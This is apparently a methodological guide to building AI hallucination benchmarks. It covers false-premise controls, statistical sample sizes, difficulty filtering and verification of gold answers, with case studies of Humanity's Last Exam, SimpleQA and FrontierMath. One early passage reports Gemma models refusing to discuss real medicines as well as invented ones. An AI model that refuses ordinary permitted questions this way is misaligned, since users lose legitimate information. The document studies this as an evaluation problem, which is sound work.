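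False-premise and unanswerable prompts need controls, such as similar questions with true premises. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, fully corrected only 27.2% of false premises, although that model is now old and almost all the questions were ones that models had failed. A model that objected to every premise would have done very well on the same test.

Bang and colleagues encountered this problem with invented medicines, which they created by mixing words from real names and checking the results against a list of 250,000 drugs. Google's Gemma models refused to discuss the invented medicines, but they also refused to discuss real ones, so their refusals were not evidence of good judgement. Adding some obscure but real medicines would have exposed this in the score.

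Findings on whether models know current medical guidance better than outdated guidance seem to conflict. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) varied the year named in questions about clinical guidelines. Models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on older versions of the guidelines as on current ones. But *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose answers had changed, and the models' responses matched the older answers better than the latest ones.

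These results can both be true. The first experiment asked for a particular year's guideline. The second compared the same responses with old and new verdicts, and the models often cited old research reviews to justify wrong answers. A model may be poor at recalling what a guideline said in a given year and still repeat old findings as if they were current. A benchmark should therefore include both prompts that name a year and prompts that ask for current advice.

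### Was it missing knowledge or bad inference?

The simplest way to separate knowledge from reasoning is to tag the prompts. Zuo and colleagues had GPT-4o mark each question as mainly testing reasoning or understanding, and human reviewers found 39 errors in a sample of 890 tags (4.4%). Evaluators can use the tags to score the two types of question separately, but the tags don't show why a model failed a particular one, because a model can get a reasoning question wrong by not knowing a fact.

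Paired prompts are more informative. The builder asks the same question twice, once with the necessary facts and once without them, and can add a third prompt that asks for the fact alone. Take a contract dispute in England and Wales, where someone normally has six years to sue over a breach:

- **Fact alone:** How many years does someone in England and Wales normally have to sue over a breach of a simple contract? (Six.)
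- **Fact supplied:** The time limit for suing is six years from the breach. The breach happened on 10 June 2021. In which year does the time limit end? (2027.)
- **Fact withheld:** A breach of a simple contract happened in England on 10 June 2021. In which year does the normal time limit for suing end? (2027.)

A model that answers "2026" to the third prompt may have added wrongly, or it may have used five years, which is the usual limit in Scotland. The other two prompts help to distinguish these explanations:

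| Fact alone | Fact supplied | Fact withheld | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missing knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Bad inference |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The model has the fact but doesn't use it without a reminder |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both, or a misread question |

One set of answers is weak evidence, because a model may answer differently the next time. The pattern over a hundred sets is much more reliable.

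Krohn-Grimberghe ran a large experiment of this kind on MedCalc-Bench, which has 1,100 patient descriptions and asks for the result of a clinical formula or scoring system. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, got 571 right (51.9%) without the formula and 896 (81.5%) with it. Supplying the formula corrected at least 325 of its 529 failures, or 61%. Adding step-by-step instructions raised the score only to 82.0%. On a sample of 275 questions, the related GLM-4.7 improved from 36.0% to 85.5%. The two models' starting scores aren't comparable, because the models could run Python through different software and GLM-4.6V may have run it more often.

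Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas. This is probably too high, because several of the formulas have more than one valid version, and the prompt that supplied the formula also showed which version the benchmark used. A model that correctly applied the 2009 kidney equation could fail the prompt without the formula and pass the one with it, even if it lacked no medical knowledge. A fairer comparison would name the version in both prompts and supply the formula in only one.

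With the formula and the extra instructions, GLM-4.6V still got 198 questions wrong. GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search and other tools, solved 140 of them. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed only half of the remaining 58 failures (29) to the model and 19 to faults in the benchmark, and could not decide about the other 10.

Other studies differ on which cause matters more. Eleven doctors reviewed 75 examples of model reasoning for *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) and found that limited medical knowledge was the main problem. In *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering* (2025), where a small model could consult retrieved documents, the most common cause was bad reasoning from relevant documents, at 42.4%. The documents probably explain much of the difference, because they prevent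 many knowledge failures and so leave reasoning failures as a larger share of the rest, even if the model reasons no worse.

A benchmark that labels each step of a model's reasoning also needs a rule for errors that carry into later steps. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) marks a step as a factual error only if the step itself makes a false or unsupported claim, so a mistake is counted once, at the step where it began. In the contract example, "the time limit is five years" fails, but "so it ends in 2026" passes as a valid inference from a false premise.

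### Writing rules and what they exclude

A short-answer prompt should have one correct answer, give all the context needed to reach it, and state both the answer format and the date for which the answer is valid. "What is the maximum dose of paracetamol?" meets none of these requirements. The answer could be for one dose or a whole day, for a child or an adult, in tablets or milligrams. A better version is "Under UK guidance as of January 2026, what is the most paracetamol, in milligrams, that a healthy adult weighing 70 kg should take in a single dose?"

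Cheng and colleagues have similar rules for FACTS Parametric. Each question must ask for a single fact, and the answer must either never change or be tied to a date given in the question. They also avoid yes-or-no questions because a model can guess the answer. DoseBench includes such questions despite this risk, since people do ask whether a dose is safe. A sensible compromise is to ask both whether the dose is safe and what limit that answer is based on.

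Someone still has to check each question against the rules. One published FACTS Parametric question asks for the record of the boxer Cristian Mijares, with the answer 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. The question has no date, so another fight would make the answer wrong. For FACTS Search, a companion set for models with web access, three people checked whether each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. This check is worth copying, though five years is optimistic for medicine or tax law.

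The rules also exclude a lot of real expert work. Alansari and Luqman removed questions on which reliable sources disagreed, and they dropped law because the answers vary between countries. They could have kept many legal questions by naming the country. But questions like "Should this client settle?" or "Which of these three treatments suits this patient?" have no single short answer, however they are worded. A high score on short questions shows that a model recalls facts accurately, but it is much weaker evidence that the model gives sound advice in a two-page answer.

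The builder can add a smaller set of prompts that need long answers. In their benchmark of questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each answer. A response passes if it covers those facts and contradicts no known facts. The same method would work for a treatment plan or a legal memo, although experts would need much longer to prepare each prompt. Long-answer and short-answer prompts should have separate scores.

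After editing, the builder should recount the prompts by topic and kind. Zhu and colleagues balanced their categories before physicians reviewed the questions and rejected a third of them, which could easily have upset the balance. The builder should also check for near-duplicates. Zuo and colleagues compared questions by both wording and meaning and removed 54.

The last step is to fix the list of prompts before testing any models for publication. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, did this publicly by preregistering its dataset. It found that the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Preregistration makes it harder for critics or the companies to argue that the researchers picked the questions after seeing the answers.

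### How many prompts are enough

The uncertainty in an error rate depends on how many independent prompts lie behind it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas, where p is the error rate and n is the number of prompts:

> standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)
>
> 95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

With 500 independent prompts and an error rate of 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500) = 0.0179, so the 95% confidence interval is 20% plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 2 points would take about 1,537 prompts. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many prompts.

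Prompts are often not independent. If a builder writes five questions about each drug, a model that knows little about one drug may miss all five. For groups of equal size m, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information is:

> effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 500 prompts in groups of five and a within-group correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 227. The interval widens from 3.5 points to 5.2. Similarly, SimpleQA's 119 near-identical questions about Colombian municipalities provide much less information than 119 unrelated questions would. Prompts about the same fact also form a group, so 100 sets of three shouldn't count as 300 independent prompts.

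Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage roughly tripled the standard error of real results on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, from 0.44 to 1.34. The standard error rose by only 10% on RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage. A builder who has a choice should therefore write one question about each of 500 drugs rather than five about each of 100.

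Asking a model the same question several times helps less than adding questions. Repeating questions reduces the uncertainty from randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

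Scores for single topics need particular care. The public version of AA-Omniscience has 600 questions, an average of 14 for each of the 42 topics, and Jackson and colleagues warn that topic scores from it are unreliable. If a model made no errors on 14 prompts, the usual formula would give an error rate of 0% with no uncertainty, whereas an exact binomial calculation puts the upper limit at about 23%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual formula for sets of fewer than a few hundred questions. Of the methods it tested on grouped questions, only a Bayesian one that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

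All these intervals assume that the prompts are a random sample from a larger pool. If experts chose them deliberately, the interval describes how the results might vary if similar experts wrote another set in the same way. It doesn't cover the difference between the experts' questions and the ones users would ask, and a larger set from the same experts won't reduce that difference.

Comparing two models usually takes more prompts than measuring one. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates how many questions a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given gap. For error rates of 20% and 15%, the standard approximation is:

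> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900

Each model needs that many prompts if the two models answer different ones. If both answer the same prompts, the builder can compare their results prompt by prompt, which removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, about 450 shared prompts are enough.

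## Selecting hard prompts by what models get wrong

Easy prompts soon stop separating good models from better ones. If two models answer 475 and 480 of 500 prompts correctly, the comparison depends on a few prompts, and most of the experts' work has gone into questions both models can already answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, gives the example of MMLU, an older academic test on which leading models score above 90%.

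Many builders use a difficulty filter, which keeps only the prompts that chosen models answer wrongly. SimpleQA, for example, filtered its prompts against GPT-4. Filtering takes little effort and makes a set harder, but it also makes wrong gold answers much more common and distorts the scores of the models used in the filter.

### How the filter works

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Someone writes a prompt and its gold answer.
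2. The builder runs the prompt through one or more filter models.
3. A person or an automated grader compares each response with the gold answer.
4. The builder keeps the prompt if enough of the responses are wrong.
5. Experts review the prompts that remain.

The rule in step 4 matters because models don't always give the same answer. If a model gets a prompt right on half its tries, the prompt has a 50% chance of passing the filter when the model is tested once, but only about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) when the model must fail four tries out of four.

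A hallucination benchmark also needs a rule for abstentions. If the builder counts "I don't know" as a failure, the filter will keep some prompts on which models abstain, and these may produce few hallucinations.

### How wrong gold answers build up

A prompt also passes the filter when its gold answer is wrong and the model is right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate prompts (5%) have wrong gold answers that no model matches. If the filter model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly, the filter removes 760 of them and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 prompts with wrong gold answers, which make up 21% of the final 240.

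If e is the share of wrong gold answers among the candidates and a is the filter model's accuracy on sound prompts, then:

> share wrong after filtering = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The result gets worse as the filter model gets better:

| Filter model's accuracy | Sound prompts left | Wrongly keyed prompts left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |
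| 80% | 190 | 50 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51.3% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84.0% |

On the set left by the 80% filter, a model that never made a mistake would appear to hallucinate 21% of the time. To keep wrong gold answers to 5% of the final set, the builder would have to start with only about 1% wrong, or about 0.3% with the 95% filter. Few people who write difficult questions in a specialised field are that accurate.

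The calculation assumes that when a gold answer is wrong, no model gives that same answer. But a model and a question writer may have relied on the same bad source, in which case their answers match and the filter removes the prompt. If that happened with 10 of the 50 wrong gold answers, the share of wrong gold answers after the 80% filter would be 17% instead of 21%.

### How the organisers built Humanity's Last Exam

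The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 public questions from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It tests academic knowledge and reasoning in general, with 41% of questions in mathematics, 11% in biology and medicine, and 7% in chemistry, but a hallucination benchmark built the same way would have the same problems.

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors submitted a question, a gold answer and a written solution. The organisers tested each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question went forward only if the models could not solve it. A multiple-choice question went forward if they did worse on average than random guessing.

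The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper. The organisers picked the winners themselves, so contributors had a reason to write good questions as well as hard ones. Still, contributors earned nothing for a question unless the models failed it, and they could alter a question and try again.

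Economist Writing Every Day's *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* describes one contributor's search for questions that models get wrong. Top models did well even on unusually tricky tables of regression results. The contributor's son suggested asking for hyperfactorials (products such as 1¹ × 2² × 3³). Every model got these wrong, but the reviewers rejected the question as too simple.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed the model check and went to reviewers. If 5% of all attempts had wrong gold answers that no model matched, that would be 3,500 attempts, or 27% of those the reviewers saw. The real percentage is unknown, and many attempts were probably new versions of the same question. But even a modest error rate among contributors would have given the reviewers many wrong answers to catch.

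The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields. Each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor improve it, and then organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection. However, the instructions did not require reviewers to verify a whole solution if this would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a question meant to be hard for specialists.

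### The 2025 audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It reported that 29% (plus or minus 3.7 percentage points) had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. FutureHouse thought this happened because the incentive to write questions that models fail had produced "gotcha" questions that confused even the people writing and reviewing them.

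*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse checked the answers to 321 questions using independent experts and Crow, an agent that searches and reads papers. They found that the literature contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% were "nuanced", meaning that the verdict depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a vetted subset, which it lists as having 149 questions.

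One disputed HLE question asks how long a single-dose ampoule stays usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The gold answer was one hour, based on a US pharmacy standard. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the standard's one-hour limit applies only to vials and that staff should use an ampoule immediately. If they are right, the filter would have counted the correct answer, "immediately", as a failure, making the question more likely to enter the benchmark.

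The audit also has weaknesses. FutureHouse's own AI agent did part of the checking, and a conflict with published papers doesn't prove an error, because papers can be wrong and HLE accepted questions based on unpublished research.

Another disputed question is about what biologists have recorded adult snakeflies eating, and the gold answer is nectar. FutureHouse cited research that had found aphids and pollen, but no nectar, in the stomachs of related insects. It conceded that the work behind HLE's answer might exist. One reliable record would make the gold answer correct, so failing to find one doesn't prove the answer wrong.

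The stated margin of 3.7 points also looks too small. The standard formula gives about 5 points for 321 questions, and neither figure accounts for mistaken verdicts by the auditors. The result covers only two subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* called the answers "wrong or misleading", a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

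HLE's organisers then checked a subset of the biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. In a revised version of their paper, Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They argued that FutureHouse's method was close to flagging a question whenever a single reviewer objected, a rule that raised their own figure to 25%. The number of experts who had to object seems to account for most of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29%, although the two teams didn't check the same set of questions.

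Phan and colleagues give a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. An expert can dispute a correct answer or accept a wrong one, so this isn't the same as the error rate. But if 15.4% of the gold answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would still be marked wrong on about 385 of the 2,500. The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the benchmark meant for continuing updates.

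*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the HLE paper, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, after these exchanges. It still describes each question as having a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", which is hard to reconcile with the organisers' own disagreement rates.

### What happened when another team corrected the questions

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger check, followed in February 2026 and covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately, and several models tried each question eight times. Internal experts used this evidence to pass 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs for faulty questions, and the internal experts chose or combined these repairs to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining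 689 stayed unresolved.

One correction concerned a patient with complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of muscles that move the eye. The gold answer for the site of the damage was the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem, but it should have been the midbrain.

Some revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect scores, and others fixed notation, so these numbers don't mean that 73% of HLE was wrong. The table gives percentage accuracy on the text-only questions. "Revised questions" are those whose wording or gold answer changed.

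| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
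| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The corrections hardly changed the order of the models, but they did change some of the gaps between scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 5.1 points behind Qwen3-Max-Thinking before the corrections and 1.8 points behind afterwards.

The scores also allow a rough estimate of how many questions had a fault that mattered. GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points overall and 38 points on the revised questions. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up about 26% of the set (10/38). The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models. Some of the revised questions had only faulty wording, not a wrong gold answer.

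By the same reasoning, GPT-5.2 answered about 40% of the unrevised questions correctly and 52.5% of the corrected ones, while Grok 4.1 Fast answered about 24% and 43%. The filter probably explains much of the difference. Questions got into HLE because models failed to give the gold answer, so even an easy question could get in if its gold answer was wrong. Once corrected, such a question is often easier than the rest.

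However, how the team made the corrections may explain some of the difference. Some corrections came from models, and experts may tend to accept an answer that several models share. The unrevised questions also probably include the 689 unresolved ones, some of which may still have wrong answers. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking's overall gain of 8.2 points was not unusual.

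The corrections also made models look less overconfident. HLE's organisers asked each model how confident it was in its answers, and concluded that models often give wrong answers with high confidence. They measured this with calibration error, which is high when a model's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28, so some of its apparent overconfidence had come from faults in the questions.

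### Bias against the filter models

Filtering also makes the models used for it look worse than equally good models that weren't used. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 sound prompts correctly. They both miss the same 100 prompts, and each misses another 100 that the other gets right. Filtering with model A keeps only the 200 prompts it missed. If both models repeat their answers, A scores 0% on those prompts and B scores 50%.

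HLE's published scores are consistent with this bias but don't establish its size. The four filter models named above scored between 2.7% and 8.0%, while the later Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%. Much of the gap probably reflects real improvement, since the later models were better in general. The organisers acknowledge that the filter partly caused the low scores. They also attribute the filter models' few correct answers to random variation between runs, and warn that small changes near zero aren't strong evidence of progress.

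The simplest remedy is to filter with models that the benchmark won't rank. Cheng and colleagues chose open models for the FACTS Parametric filter because they planned to rank proprietary ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the ranked models, still supplied the provisional gold answers, using web search, and the team then applied its Wikipedia rule to them. It later came second on the test with 63.2%, behind Gemini 3 Pro. The process may have favoured facts that Gemini models handle well, although people checked the answers and the test itself allowed no searching. A builder can reduce this risk by taking the provisional answers from experts or from a model that is not being ranked.

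For FACTS Search, the same team removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, then ranked that model with search turned on. It had the lowest accuracy of the 15 models, 60.0%, compared with 67.9% for GPT-5 mini and 67.3% for Grok 4 Fast. On FACTS Parametric, it had scored 30.6%, nearly twice as much as either of them. The filter may have caused this reversal, or Gemini 2.5 Flash may be worse at using a search tool.

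### Checking gold answers after filtering

Choosing unranked filter models doesn't remove wrong gold answers, which pass any filter whose models answer correctly. Experts therefore have to check the gold answers after filtering. In the 1,000-prompt example with the 80% filter, they would have only 240 prompts to check, including all 50 with wrong gold answers.

If the experts find and remove 40 of the 50 prompts with wrong gold answers, 200 prompts remain, and 5% of them have wrong answers. If a rushed review finds only 25, the share is 11.6%. With the 95% filter, even the careful review leaves 10 wrong answers among about 58 prompts, or 17%. A builder who filters with a very strong model therefore needs unusually thorough checks.

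Cheng and colleagues filtered the FACTS Parametric questions before annotators checked the gold answers. The annotators searched the web instead of relying only on the page they had been given. They marked a gold answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they could find no support for it, or if sources disagreed. When a simple correction would fix the problem, one annotator proposed it and a new annotator decided whether to keep the question.

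A corrected prompt may no longer be hard, since the filter models may already have given the right answer. The builder should run the filter again on corrected prompts and move the easy ones to a separate set. Keeping them in the main set would make that set easier than described.

When time is short, it makes sense to start by checking prompts on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the gold answer. Zhai and colleagues treated extreme disagreement between models and the gold answer as a reason for experts to look again. Builders shouldn't change the answer automatically, because several models can make the same mistake. They should also check some prompts on which models disagree with each other, or they will miss wrong gold answers to questions that are also hard for models.

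### Why a filtered score isn't an ordinary error rate

Even if every gold answer is correct, an error rate from a filtered set applies only to prompts that the filter models got wrong. Suppose a filter keeps 200 of 1,000 prompts, and a new model answers 60% of those 200 wrongly. Its error rate on the original 1,000 would be 12% if it got all 800 removed prompts right, but 36% if it got 30% of them wrong.

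A builder can estimate the missing part by keeping an unfiltered random sample of the original pool or, with less work, a random sample of the removed prompts. If the new model gets 5% of that second sample wrong, its estimated error rate on the original pool is:

> 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%

The gold answers in this sample should be fairly quick to check, because at least one model has already matched each of them. They still need some checking in case the model and the question writer made the same mistake.

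The 16% applies to ordinary use only if the original pool represents the questions people ask. The builder also has to save the removed prompts when the filter runs. Experts never reviewed the roughly 57,000 attempts that failed HLE's difficulty check, so those attempts can't serve as a ready-made sample of easier questions.

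## Establishing the gold answer

A difficulty filter keeps questions with wrong gold answers, so the builder needs a procedure that produces few wrong answers and catches most of those it does produce. The main decisions are how many experts review each question, whether they see a proposed answer first, and which sources they use.

### What each procedure catches

| Procedure | Usually catches | Often misses |
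|---|---|---|
| One expert writes the answer and another reviews it | Slips, missing units, weak evidence | Errors in a long argument that reads well |
| Two experts answer without seeing each other's answer | One person's mistakes, ambiguous questions | Errors that both copied from the same source |
| Experts check a proposed answer | Answers that sources plainly contradict | Plausible wrong answers, other correct answers |
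| A panel discusses the question until it agrees | Missing conditions, differences between specialties | Mistakes by the most senior or confident member |

Review by a second expert is the cheapest method, but it's easy to do badly. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam, for example, didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote the problems and other mathematicians reviewed them, but when Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 problems still needed correction.

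That estimate turned out to be far too low. In May 2026 a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrections and 12 removals. The earlier reviewers may have considered some of these faults too minor to count, but not the fatal ones. More likely, they missed errors because a reviewer who follows someone else's solution tends to accept the steps that the writer found convincing, whereas a person who solves the problem afresh may never take those steps.

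A panel can catch more mistakes than a single expert if its members first work separately. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). But if two of them always defer to the third, the panel's accuracy stays at 80% and it costs three times as much as one expert. Members should therefore write down their answers and reasons before discussing them, and the benchmark builder should keep those first answers.

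Requiring every rater to agree is stricter than a majority vote. In FACTS Search, Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if all three raters passed it. If each rater independently passes a sound question 95% of the time, this rule discards about 14% of sound questions (1 − 0.95³), probably including many of the harder ones.

### Anchoring on a proposed answer

FACTS Parametric used the third procedure. Three annotators each saw the question, the candidate answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro and a web address that might support it. Cheng and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with one another or rejected Gemini's answer.

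Showing annotators a proposed answer risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. An annotator who is shown "206 °C" as the boiling point of triphosgene may search for "triphosgene 206", find a page with that number and stop. An annotator who starts without an answer is more likely to notice that other sources give 203 °C. The published gold answer accepts 203 to 206 °C.

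A builder can estimate how many wrong answers checkers miss by planting some. Suppose checkers receive 450 real candidate answers and 50 planted wrong ones. They reject 40 of the 50, so they catch about 80% of wrong answers. If they also reject 36 of the real candidates, all of them correctly, the real set probably contained about 45 wrong answers (36 / 0.8). About nine remain among the 414 that the checkers accepted, or 2.2%. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

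Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, planted items of this kind among claims from long AI-written research reports. PhD-level specialists, working alone on topics in their own fields, judged only 60.8% of the planted claims correctly. Four-fifths of these claims were false, so rejecting them all would have scored about 80%, and the specialists were evidently too willing to accept claims as true.

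The same experts then reviewed verdicts from AI agents, each with its evidence, and decided whether the new argument was better than the existing one. After four rounds, their accuracy on the planted claims was 90.9%, much higher than before they saw the agents' verdicts. This result supports showing experts competing evidence, but it doesn't justify showing them a single candidate answer with a link, which might still anchor them. The experts in this experiment were comparing two arguments instead of approving one answer, they had more time, and the agents improved with each round.

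It is safest for each expert to answer alone and save that answer before seeing the proposed answer and its evidence. As another precaution, *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test in which questions can have several correct options, showed reviewers the reference answer beside four anonymous answers from different models, which gave them specific alternatives to consider. A third annotator settled disagreements or discarded the question. Of 1,650 questions, the team dropped 47 for ambiguity or disagreement and another 46 for poor quality.

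A cheaper remedy is to have checkers look for other correct answers too, as the uniqueness check in FACTS Search did, so that even an anchored rater has a reason to keep searching.

### When two experts make the same mistake

Two experts who work separately can still agree on an error if they look it up in the same place. Suppose they answer 1,000 questions. On 30 of them, the standard reference is wrong and both experts copy it. On the other 970, each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated:

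| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right (970 × 0.9²) | about 786 |
| Both wrong in the same way by coincidence | about 1 |
| Both wrong because of the shared source | 30 |
| Answers differ, so the builder removes the question | about 183 |

The builder keeps 817 questions, of which 31 (3.8%) have wrong gold answers. Nearly all of these errors come from the reference book both experts used, so a third expert using the same book would also mark those answers as correct.

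Asking for two sources helps only if they are independent. Two websites that repeat a figure from the same press release count as one source, and so do a textbook and the lecture notes based on it. In a specialised field, one expert could start from the primary document, such as a statute or a drug's product label, and the other from a current reference work. Each expert should record where the information in their source came from.

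### SimpleQA's 3% error rate

Two human annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, independently answered every SimpleQA question. The first wrote the question and its answer and linked to a supporting page. The second answered the question without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the answers matched, the second trainer judged that it had one indisputable answer that would not change, and the trainers' two to four sources came from at least two different websites.

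They then gave a random sample of 1,000 finished questions to a third trainer. An automated grader marked 94.4% of this trainer's answers correct, which left 56 mismatches. Wei and colleagues read all of them:

| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader wrongly marked a correct answer | 15 |
| The third trainer gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted the source they had cited | 6 |
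| The question or gold answer was faulty | 28 |

Half of the mismatches came from faults in the benchmark, and Wei and colleagues put its error rate at around 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one asking for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. Others had two correct answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. In another case, History.com and Wikipedia gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

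By the usual formula, 28 faults in 1,000 gives a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 3.8%. That interval accounts only for sampling error. The check couldn't find errors that all three trainers shared, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Wei and colleagues also assumed that the grader never passed a wrong answer from the third trainer. The true error rate is therefore probably higher than 3%, though the study doesn't show by how much.

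Thirteen of the 56 mismatches in the study were the third trainer's own mistakes, so the builders would have introduced new errors if they had automatically replaced the gold answer whenever the third trainer disagreed.

### Why SimpleQA Verified removed 12%

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
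| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove similar questions | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove non-numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 |
| Remove numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that leading models all answered correctly | 1,000 |

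Most of the cuts were made for reasons other than wrong answers. Besides the 119 questions about Colombian municipalities, Haas and colleagues found eight about Indian vehicle registration codes and seven that asked for the season and episode of an event in *South Park*. They suspect that annotators reused templates because they had an incentive to write questions quickly.

The two source checks removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 11.9%, about four times the original estimate of SimpleQA's error rate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Wei and colleagues checked a random sample, whereas earlier steps had made the 1,218 questions harder than the original set. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, or drop some from an overrepresented topic, they preferred to keep those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. Selecting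 harder questions in this way also raises the proportion with wrong gold answers. If it had kept every question with a wrong gold answer but only half of the sound ones, an error rate of 3% would have become 5.8%.

The two teams also counted different things. Haas and colleagues compared the original sources with the results of AI models that could search the web. They removed a numeric question if any source differed from the gold answer by more than 5%. A correct gold answer could fail this test because one of the other sources was wrong. But they also corrected some faulty answers and kept those questions, so the 145 removals don't include every fault they found. Checking a random sample of the original set with the new method would have allowed a fair comparison.

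### GPQA's expert validation

GPQA (2023) is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. An expert wrote each question, and two other experts in the same field tried to answer it. The writer could revise the question after the first expert's attempt. Three skilled people from other fields also tried each question, with web access, to show how hard it was for non-experts.

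On the full set of 546 questions, the expert validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the other cases, they later recognised that they had made a mistake. If those cases are not counted as disagreements, agreement rises to 74%. The remaining 26% could be faulty questions, but some were probably sound questions that the validators got wrong without realising it.

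The 198-question Diamond set, which most model developers use, contains questions that both validators answered correctly or that one missed through a clear mistake. This is a much stronger check, but validators can still choose the intended answer for the wrong reason. One physics question had incorrect wording and an error in a formula, yet experts could find the intended option by elimination.

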